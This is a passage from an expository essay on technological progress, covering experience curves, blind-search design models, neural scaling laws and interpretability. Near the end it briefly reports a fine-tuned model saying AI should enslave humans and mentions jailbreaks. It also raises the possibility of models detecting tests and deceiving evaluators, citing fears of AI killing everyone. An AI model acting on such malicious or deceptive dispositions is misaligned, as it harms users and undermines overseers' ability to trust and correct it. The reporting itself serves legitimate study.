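where C₀ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly the cost falls. A typical value of w is 0.32. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, the 200th aeroplane then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 80% as much as the 200th. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, note that Wright considered only a fixed design, which workers learned to build more cheaply. Later researchers applied his law to whole industries whose products changed over the years.

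Wright's law doesn't by itself produce exponential improvement over time. A factory that builds 100 aeroplanes a year needs one year to go from 100 to 200, two more to reach 400 and another four to reach 800, so each 20% saving takes twice as long as the last. But if total production grows exponentially, the doublings come at regular intervals. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law then turns into a Moore-type curve. If production grows as e^(gt), cost falls as

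e^(−wgt).

Solar panel production was doubling roughly every three years around 2010. With w at 0.32, that pace would cut the cost by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with five other laws, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, each spanning 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to a given past year and checked its forecasts against later data. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. Total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the values of w were close to those that Sahal's formula implies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) also gives Wright's law only a slight advantage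 over Moore's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by about as much.

The two laws still make different predictions when production changes pace. If solar production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster too, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to decide between the laws. Even with more cases, the cause would be hard to establish, because a product that gets cheaper also sells better.

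Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many industries, including brewing, where it is slower than in computing. This corrects the common belief, expressed by Bill Gates, that such improvement is rare and that computing has spoiled us. Nobody expects a singularity in brewing, so an exponential curve is weak evidence that a technology is heading for anything like one.

Science may have been necessary for these improvements even though neither law includes a variable for it. In most modern industries research has grown along with production, so a curve fitted to production also captures any contribution from research. Finding out whether trial and error alone could produce such a curve requires a model of that process.

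### Blind search

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, did this with a very simple model. A technology consists of components, each with a cost, and a change to one component also changes the costs of some others. The designer repeats three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
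3. Keep the change if the total cost of that group falls, and otherwise go back to the old version.

This is even cruder than parameter variation, in which the engineer at least chooses which feature to change and remembers the results.

Suppose first that there is only one component, whose cost can be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If its present cost is c, a new draw is cheaper with probability c, and a cheaper draw costs c/2 on average. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or

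dc/dt = −c²/2,

and after many attempts the cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts so far. At a cost of 0.5, every second attempt succeeds, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Each success cuts the cost by half on average, and the next one then takes about twice as many attempts.

Connections between components make the search much slower. If a change affects d components, counting the one the designer picked, then d random costs must add up to less than before. When the group's cost C has halved, success is half as likely for d = 1 but only an eighth as likely for d = 3. The model also has a parameter γ for the difficulty of improving a single component, defined so that the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. The chance of success is then proportional to C^(γd), and the average saving per success to C, which gives

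dC/dt ∝ −C^(γd + 1), and so C ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

In a real design, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can become cheaper when the designer changes it or another component that affects it, and how fast its cost falls depends on whichever of these changes involves the fewest components. The component whose cost falls most slowly eventually accounts for most of the total cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call the smallest number of components involved in a change that can make this slowest component cheaper the design complexity, d*, which replaces d in the formula. The table shows its effect when γ = 1.

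| Design complexity d* | Total attempts for a tenfold cost cut | Cost after total attempts double | Yearly fall in cost if total attempts grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 71% | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 times as many | 79% | 6% |
| 6 | 1 million times as many | 89% | 3% |

The row for d* = 3 is close to the 80% that studies of Wright's law typically report. So a designer who understands nothing can produce a realistic curve, and can keep cost falling exponentially as long as the number of attempts grows exponentially.

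The model also contains a version of the complexity brake, because each success makes the next one less likely, and d* determines how strongly the brake acts. Growing effort can offset it, as it did when chip companies hired more researchers. If effort doesn't grow, the cost no longer falls exponentially. A designer who has made the same number of attempts every year for ten years, and continues at that rate, would cut the cost to a tenth of its present level in year 100 if d* = 1, and in year 10,000 if d* = 3.

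The number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A chip with billions of transistors can improve quickly if each affects only a few others, while a machine with fifty closely connected parts may hardly improve at all. If one component is a bottleneck, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply when a rare attempt succeeds. Uneven progress therefore does not prove that engineers were waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

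The model's weakness is that it assumes improvement can always continue. It lets costs fall towards zero, so there is always a cheaper version to find. But if $20 of a product's $100 price pays for material that no redesign can save, searching cannot bring the price below $20. The designer in the model also cannot change which components exist or how they connect, so he would never come up with Watt's separate condenser.

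McNerney and colleagues concede that a designer who used science and past experience should do better than one who made changes at random. The model can capture some of this advantage through γ, which they say reflects the skill of inventors as well as the difficulty of the problem. If better knowledge cut γ from 1 to 0.5, a tenfold cost reduction at d* = 3 would take about 32 times as many attempts instead of 1,000 times as many. Improvement in this model doesn't require science, but science could greatly reduce the number of attempts needed.

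### Testing the effect of connections

Engineers sometimes draw charts of which parts of a machine affect which others, and McNerney and colleagues suggested comparing such charts with the machine's record of improvement. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) could find only one public chart for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they used patents instead.

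The researchers read 60 patents to see which words inventors use when parts interfere with one another, and chose six, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". They then counted these words in the 100 or so most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies. Relative to their length, aircraft patents used the words most often and CT scanner patents least often. If connections between parts slow a technology down in proportion to their number, its rate of improvement should vary with one divided by the word count. The correlation was 0.56, and the probability of chance alone producing one that strong was about 0.002.

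A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 technologies and got correlations between 0.41 and 0.81. One odd technology therefore probably didn't produce the result, but the repeats aren't independent confirmation, because all the selections came from the same 27 technologies. The words are also a crude measure of interference. The researchers rejected "problem" after finding that in 42% of cases it had nothing to do with interference. Inventors in an old field may also write more about failures because the field has run out of easy gains, regardless of its connections.

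The study is moderately good evidence that connected designs improve more slowly. It provides little evidence about whether engineers search blindly, since connections would presumably hinder a designer with a good theory too.

### When ideas run out

Basnet and Magee's own model, from the year before their patent study, does include science. They divide knowledge into understanding and operating ideas, which roughly match Mokyr's two kinds. Sending light down a glass fibre, for example, is an operating idea that uses the way light reflects inside glass. They call an operating idea basic if it is the first to use a natural effect, and treat all the others as combinations of earlier ones.

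Every year each idea gets, on average, one chance to combine with another, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. A pool of N ideas makes N/2 pairs, so the next year's pool is

N × (1 + p/2).

With p = 0.25 the pool grows by 12.5% a year and doubles about every six years. If inventors could use the same basic idea over and over in one combination, this could continue forever. Basnet and Magee thought that unrealistic and allowed each basic idea only once per combination. The number of possible ideas is then finite. From n basic ideas, inventors can make at most

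2ⁿ − 1

ideas, counting the basic ones themselves. Five basic ideas allow 31, ten allow 1,023, and twenty allow 1,048,575.

If science supplies nothing after the start, the pool first grows exponentially, then slows and stops at this limit. At full speed, it would take about 15 years to use up the possibilities of five basic ideas, 39 years for ten and 92 years for twenty. It would take somewhat longer in practice because growth slows near the end. With twenty ideas, the pool would grow at a steady exponential rate for the first sixty years, with no new science and no sign of the coming slowdown. In this model, even a long, smooth trend doesn't prove that a technology has become independent of science, because people may not yet have used up the science they started with.

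In the full simulation, science also grows by combination, and a new basic idea appears each time the total explanatory reach of science has grown by a factor R since the last one. Technology helps science in return, because the simulation represents scientists' need for instruments by capping the reach of science at a limit that rises with the number of operating ideas. The table gives the pool's average growth per year in nine sets of runs.

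| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Pools that began with five ideas and rarely received new ones stalled repeatedly, each time until science provided a new idea. The pool with ten ideas and R = 5 had a normal average, but it grew smoothly for a long time and then began to stall too.

To prevent this, science needs to produce one new basic idea every six years in the long run, because each new idea doubles the limit and the pool takes six years to double. Linden's "stubbornly linear" science could therefore support exponential technology, if linear progress means a constant number of new basic ideas per decade. But under the rule with R = 3, the reach of science must triple for every new basic idea, so it would have to grow by about 20% a year. Basnet and Magee report similar results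 when a fixed increase in reach, rather than a fixed ratio, triggers the new idea, and under that rule linear growth could again be enough. They also say that nobody can test the details of the exchange. The critics' premise that science doesn't advance exponentially is therefore consistent with either outcome, depending on how one measures science.

### Why some technologies improve faster

The pool of ideas is open to every technology, yet rates of improvement range from 3% to 65% a year across the 28 technologies that Magee and his colleagues have measured. Basnet and Magee explain the differences with the formula

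rate of improvement = K × A/d,

where K is the growth rate of the pool, d is the number of components that a change affects, as in McNerney's model with γ = 1, and A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size. If engineers shrink every feature of a chip by 10%, computing per unit of volume rises by a factor of 1/0.9³, or 37%, so A is about 3. If they make a combustion engine 10% larger, its power per unit of volume rises by 10% at most, so A is no more than about 1.

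Chips have in fact improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling accounts for a factor of three, and connections would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. That is plausible, but two technologies are too few for a test, and Basnet and Magee say that a test would need reliable values of A for at least ten. They cite other work in support of a different prediction, that the random variation in a technology's rate of improvement grows in proportion to the rate.

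In this model, a technology's own research effort hardly matters because every technology draws on the same pool. Earlier work by Magee and a colleague found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and its number of patents. This fits poorly with the usual reading of Wright's law, in which people improve a product by making more of it, and with McNerney's model, in which each technology depends on its own attempts.

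In both models, however, exponential improvement requires exponentially growing effort. Basnet and Magee's model assumes that every idea gets a chance to combine every year, so the number of attempts grows as fast as the pool. If inventors made only five attempts a year, the pool would gain 1.25 ideas a year and grow linearly. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that their result depends on this assumption, and point out that patents, research spending and the number of engineers have all grown roughly exponentially.

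The two models differ on the role of science because they rest on different assumptions about what is left to find. McNerney's designer can always find a cheaper version, while Basnet and Magee's inventors run out of combinations. Neither assumption comes from data. Basnet and Magee say their model agrees with history because simulations with few basic ideas resemble the slow, halting progress before the late eighteenth century. But they based the model's exchange between science and technology partly on Mokyr's account of that history, so the agreement is weak support. Nobody has an independent way to count a society's basic ideas either, so we can't say how close any real technology is to its limit.

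### Science as a map

Both models treat individual inventors as trying things at random. In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) argued that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out hopeless ones, and gives them reason to think that a solution exists, which encourages them to persist after failures. They expected these effects to matter most when the components are closely coupled, so that a small change to one can upset the others.

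They tested the idea on patents. They treated a patent's citations to scientific publications as a likely sign that it drew on science, estimated how coupled its components were from how easily inventors had combined them before, and measured its usefulness by the number of later patents that cited it. The results supported their thesis that science helps inventors more when they work with coupled components. However, citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, and inventors who read scientific papers may also have better laboratories and more money.

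*Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, a version for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, compares inventors without science to climbers in fog. On a single smooth mountain, they can reach the top by always walking uphill. In a range like the Alps, the same rule leaves them on a minor peak, and they need a map to know that a higher one lies across the valley. The article adds that inventions made with science as the map are on average twice as important, judging by citations, as those made by recombining standard modules. But the two groups also differ in how coupled their components are, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to science.

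The article also describes companies that test huge numbers of variants without scientific theory to guide them. Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape for the electric light, and judged them by how long the bulb stayed lit. Drug companies have had less success with this approach, partly because tests on cells predict poorly what a drug will do in a patient. Blind search needs cheap trials and a reliable test, and some technologies require a good deal of science before people have either.

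Hewlett-Packard's inkjet printer is the article's main example of a map. IBM, Xerox and others had spent millions on inkjet printing without making it reliable, because the ink, the heaters and the electrical pulses all affected one another. MIT Sloan Management Review credits Hewlett-Packard's success to an understanding of superheated liquids, but in its own account the technician John Vaught made the first breakthrough. His colleagues went to the physics journals afterwards to learn how bubbles form in hot ink, and the theory helped them turn a promising device into a product.

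Suppose a theory acts as a map that lets inventors skip nine out of ten bad attempts, so that each remaining attempt is worth ten. By McNerney's formula, this cuts cost to a tenth at d* = 1 but only to 46% at d* = 3, and in both cases cost then continues to fall at the old rate. A theory that only saves attempts would therefore help least with coupled designs, which is the opposite of what Fleming and Sorenson found for the usefulness of patents. For a theory to help more with coupled designs, inventors would have to learn from it how the components affect one another, so that they could choose several changes that work together or redesign the product so that fewer components interact.

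## Deep learning as a technology ahead of its theory

A large neural network has billions of components, and changing one of them can affect everything the network does. By the reasoning of McNerney's model, such a network should be among the hardest machines to improve without a theory. Yet engineers using deep learning have improved neural networks very quickly since 2011, with little idea of how the finished networks work. Deep learning is therefore the best test so far of Allen and Greaves's claim that building intelligent software first requires a science of cognition.

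### How training finds a program nobody designed

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. "Deep" just means that there are many layers. A language model is a network that takes in some text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. Training then repeats three steps an enormous number of times:

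1. Give the network some real text and see what probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next.
2. Calculate the loss, a number that is high when that probability is low.
3. Work out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and move the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

The rule for the last step is

new value = old value − learning rate × slope,

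where the slope measures how fast the loss rises as the parameter increases, and the learning rate is a small number that engineers choose.

Suppose a network with a single parameter w predicts w × x, and the right answer for x = 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to 1.8. The next prediction is 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. After ten steps w is about 2.99, close to the correct value of 3, which no one programmed in.

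An engineer who used parameter variation on a network with 70 billion parameters would need 70 billion trials to find every slope once. A method called backpropagation finds them all in one calculation, which takes only about twice as much computation as making a prediction. It works even though the components are connected, because the engineer knows the whole formula and can use calculus to find the effect of every tiny change.

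But the slopes don't show what the network has learned. People choose its layout, data and loss, but not the values of its parameters, and nobody can read a finished program off those values. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about the process is hidden, since researchers can record every parameter and every slope. They think the obstacle to understanding it is complexity.

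### What networks have done since 2011

In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto got 15% of images wrong in the main image-recognition contest, against 26% for the runner-up. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In a 2025 test, people chatted by text for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which the testers had told to act human, and judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The test was short, but Kurzweil had expected machines to pass for human only by the end of the decade. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that networks perform a wide array of tasks better than people do.

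Nobody worked out how human cognition works before building deep learning systems, although the artificial neuron began in the 1940s as a rough model of a real one. This contradicts Allen and Greaves's premise that nobody can create such software without first understanding cognition scientifically. A defender could reply that the premise concerned machines generally more intelligent than people, and people still argue about whether any system qualifies. But Allen and Greaves also judged that AI built from scratch was making too little progress, which now looks wrong. Good came closer in 1965, when he guessed that a large network might pick up the meanings of words without a theory of meaning.

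The other premises still hold. A fast chip can't hold a conversation without the right software, so hardware alone was not enough. The success of language models also doesn't show that the science of the mind is advancing exponentially, or even quickly. Allen and Greaves may still be right that the singularity is far away, but they would need a different argument.

### Scaling laws

Engineers can predict a network's loss rather well, even though they cannot predict what it will learn. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p were always 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were always 0.1, the loss would be 2.30.

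Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With plenty of data,

loss = (constant ÷ N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The network's shape hardly mattered, since they could vary the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. For computation the exponent was about 0.05, so halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Moore's law needs forty years to provide that many doublings.

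*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised using ten times as much computation to make a model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This turned out to be poor advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's group had extrapolated from the early stages of training, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

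Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of tokens in training. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third the cost of finite training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

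loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The table applies Hoffmann and colleagues' formula (with unrounded constants) to DeepMind's Gopher, to Chinchilla, which they built to test their advice, and to a hypothetical model with eight times as many parameters and training tokens as Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
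| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Imaginary model | 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 0.040 | 0.035 | 1.89 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla did better, as the formula implies. The imaginary model would need 64 times as much computation and would reduce the avoidable part of the loss by slightly more than half.

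Going from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.5% to 13.9%. But Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. Nobody could have calculated that score from the loss formula, which doesn't specify what a model will be able to do.

### Whether a scaling law is science

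A scaling law resembles Durand and Lesley's propeller tables. Researchers vary a few features, record the results and fit a curve. Engineers use the curve as data for deciding how to spend a training budget. It is also a finding about how networks and text behave, which puts it in Mokyr's epistemic base. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people found by measurement and could use long before anyone explained them.

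By the definition used here, though, a scaling law provides only a little understanding. It predicts the effect of making a network bigger, and did so impressively for Chinchilla, but not the effect of building a different sort of network. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) had to fit the formula again for models that fill in a whole passage gradually instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar, but the best amount of training text was 2.2 to 6.7 times larger.

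Even for ordinary models, the formula has trouble extrapolating far beyond its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it fits that data well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the small models and the large one grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the form of the curve may come from fits with too many constraints.

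The numbers were also less certain than they seemed. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of only 0.001 for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take over 600,000 training runs, but the original group probably had fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and its results implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since confirmed from the published graphs that the range should be more than forty times wider. The advice to scale model size and training text equally still stands, though developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

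### Why the curves have the slopes they do

For years nobody could explain why the loss falls along a power law or what sets the exponent. Most explanations start from patterns in the data. Word frequencies, for example, follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Debowski (2025) proved a chain of theorems leading from Zipf's law to neural scaling, but the theorems do not give the exact exponents.

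Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict a scaling exponent for the case where the amount of text is the only limit. They use two facts about language. The relation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). The next token also becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks with the number of tokens seen, n, as n^(−γ).

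A model trained on P tokens can detect a relation only if it stands out from random noise, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest distance the model can use, P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns everything within that distance, its avoidable loss is the uncertainty left at that distance, which falls as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, the researchers measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With a hundred times as much training text, a model should be able to use context about 14 times further back, and its avoidable loss should fall to 43% of what it was. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Models trained on the two collections followed the predicted slopes closely.

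This is an advance because the researchers did not choose the exponents to fit the loss curves. But the prediction is not fully independent of training. Counting every long sequence of words is impossible, so they had to measure γ with trained language models, though different kinds of model gave similar values. Their test also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and take in more than 100,000 at a time.

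Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, think the data matter much less. They argue that a network's avoidable loss has three parts, which fall as 1/width, 1/depth and 1/(training time)^(1/3), whatever the text is like. The number of parameters grows as width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, that is width³, so the cost of finite size falls as N^(−1/3). Computation is proportional to N × D, and the best plan increases both equally, so the loss falls as

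computation^(−1/6).

On this view the text affects only the coefficients, which set how high the curve sits and how large a model should be for its data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, close to one third. Liu and Gore admit that their hypothesis needs more testing, and the evidence for the width and depth rules comes from a fairly narrow range of models.

The two theories are hard to compare because Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by the amount of training text, while Liu and Gore study models that rarely train on the same text twice. One test would be to train similar models on texts with very different statistics and see whether the slopes differ. Comparing the children's stories with Wikipedia doesn't settle the question, because the gap between their predicted exponents is less than twice its uncertainty.

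If Liu and Gore are right and computation quadruples every year, the avoidable loss falls by about 21% a year. If computation stops growing, most of this improvement stops too. Much of the extra computation has come from better chips, which required a great deal of materials research. Deep learning clearly came before its theory, but its reliance on this research makes it a poor example of a technology that keeps improving while none of the science beneath it advances.

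### Is machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a prize for an old paper at NIPS, the field's leading conference. Rahimi started an argument by saying in his speech, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he was complaining about the growing number of tricks that work well in practice but that researchers barely understand. He read out an email from an engineer whose network's error rate had gone from under 25% to nearly 100% because another team changed how the software rounded numbers.

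Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they did not mean "alchemy" as an insult, since alchemy had produced practical results. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, called the comparison both insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had the theory, and he compared researchers who use only methods they understand to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. His concern was partly personal, since most of the field had abandoned neural networks for years, in part because they lacked theoretical guarantees.

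In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers could use to explain their insights to one another, not mathematics for its own sake. LeCun's precedents don't count against that request. They are good evidence that engineers needn't wait for a theory, but the steam engine also suggests that engineers work more slowly without one.

More than eight years later, Simon and colleagues concede most of Rahimi's description. They write that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning and that training large models is still more alchemy than science. But they think a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging, and they offer five lines of evidence for this.

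| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks with exact solutions | Some of them learn the strongest patterns in the data first | Each leaves out something important about real networks |
| Infinitely large networks | Theorists can calculate when a network's internal features will change during training | Real networks are finite |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Explanations are partial |
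| Theories of training settings | The learning rate should depend on the network's width | They cover only some of the settings |
| Behaviour common to many networks | Different image generators turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture | The similarity of their inner workings depends on how one measures it |

Another of their empirical laws shows how far this theory has come. Near its lowest point, the loss as a function of one parameter w looks like ½sw², where s measures how sharply it curves. Each training step then multiplies w by (1 − learning rate × s). With a learning rate of 0.1, w settles down only if s is below 2/0.1 = 20. At s = 19 the multiplier is −0.9, so w swings back and forth by less each step, while at s = 21 it is −1.1 and the swings grow.

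A cautious engineer would keep the curvature well below 20. In real networks, at least when each step uses all the training data, the curvature rises by itself to about 20 and hovers there while the loss keeps falling. Theorists have since worked out that it stops rising because the growing swings push the parameters towards a flatter region, but they still don't have a good explanation of why it rises.

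Simon and colleagues are arguing for their own field, and they say they hope to recruit people to it. Their evidence supports the modest claim that networks follow laws simple enough to study, but it is much weaker support for a complete theory. They list ten large open problems, including how to predict the exponents of scaling laws, and expect researchers to solve them in the next decade.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

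The clearest case of theory changing practice is the choice of learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training fail. Engineers used to find a good rate by trying several, which costs too much when they can afford to train a large model only once. They could tune a small model instead, but in ordinary networks the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so the small model's rate would be too high for the large one.

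Theorists worked out how to adjust training settings for a network's width. A neuron adds up signals from all the neurons in the layer below. If a training step changes each of n connections by a small amount δ, and the changes reinforce one another, the total changes by about n × δ. In a layer 32 times as wide, the same step has 32 times the effect. Engineers using Adam, a popular training method, should therefore divide the learning rate for these connections by 32. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the right value at a width of 8,192 is about 0.00025. Similar rules apply to other settings, such as the initial size of the parameters.

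In 2022, Greg Yang and his colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as large. The larger model did better than the published version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Trying ten learning rates on the full-size model would have taken ten full training runs.

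This is understanding in the strict sense, since the theory predicted the effect of a change that nobody had tried on the large model. But the mathematics is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The theory also covers only how to train a network, so engineers who apply it perfectly still won't know what the network has learned.

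### What the missing explanation costs

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that modern AI is grown, not crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers, but not the mind that results. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can reliably give such a mind the goals they intend, and that a machine far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much more hopeful but starts from the same fact. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems "are grown more than they are built".

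Amodei lists several practical problems with not understanding how models work. Developers can't rule out harmful behaviour they haven't seen. They can discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, only by trying it. Banks can't use an unexplained model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. And a network may predict something about DNA or proteins without helping biologists understand it.

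An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues shows how badly people can misjudge the effects of an untried change. They trained the language model GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, as they had intended. But about a fifth of the time it also gave malicious answers to selected questions that had nothing to do with code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers knew exactly what they had changed, but they had no theory that could predict the effect. OpenAI later found a pattern inside the model, associated with villainous characters in its training text, that helped explain the result.

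Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, look for such patterns. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers have had more success with combinations of neurons, which they call features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic found about 3% of the model's features at most. It has since replaced the model several times.

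Whether researchers can predict the effect of changing a feature is a better measure of their understanding than the number of features they have found. Sometimes they can. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers Austin. Anthropic's researchers replaced that feature with the one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. But they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

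Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and he expected something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues still called interpretability a largely qualitative science that relies on human judgement. They said the field had split between researchers who want a full explanation and those who mostly want useful interventions. They also cited a 2026 finding that how similar different networks' inner workings appear depends heavily on how researchers compare them. Interpretability is clearly advancing, but their account gives no sign that it is catching up with the models.

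### Reliable before anyone explained it

People who are less worried reply that many useful technologies were reliable long before anyone explained them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Patients could take it in the meantime because doctors could see that it worked. In the same way, a company can test a language model on the tasks it needs and use it if the error rate is low enough.

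This is a good reply for tasks where errors are easy to see and do little harm. It is limited partly by the number of tests people can run. If a model passes n random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 30,000 perfect results, that is one in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail 10,000 times a day. Similarly, people had been taking aspirin for eighty years before doctors linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children.

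The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. Aspirin is still the same molecule as in 1899, but developers replace their models every few months and people keep finding new things to ask them. Unlike a drug, a model might also be able to detect that it is being tested. Amodei points out that if a model were inclined to deceive people, watching its behaviour would be an unreliable way to find out, much like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

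## Where scientific and technological progress cannot be separated

By Mokyr's definition, a doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1900 already had some knowledge of nature, because she knew that it relieves pain. Discovering that effect was therefore a small advance in science as well as in technology. Such cases are a problem for Allen and Greaves's argument that slow science would hold back fast technology, because if the two can't be separated, it is unclear which one is supposed to be slow.

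### The case for drawing a line

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War, called basic research the pacemaker of technological progress in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In his account, scientists study nature without thinking of practical uses, and engineers later turn some of their findings into products. People now call this the linear model, and many, including Basnet and Magee, credit Bush with it. The steam engine does not fit the model at all, but the atomic bomb fits it well. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists explained it within weeks, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945.

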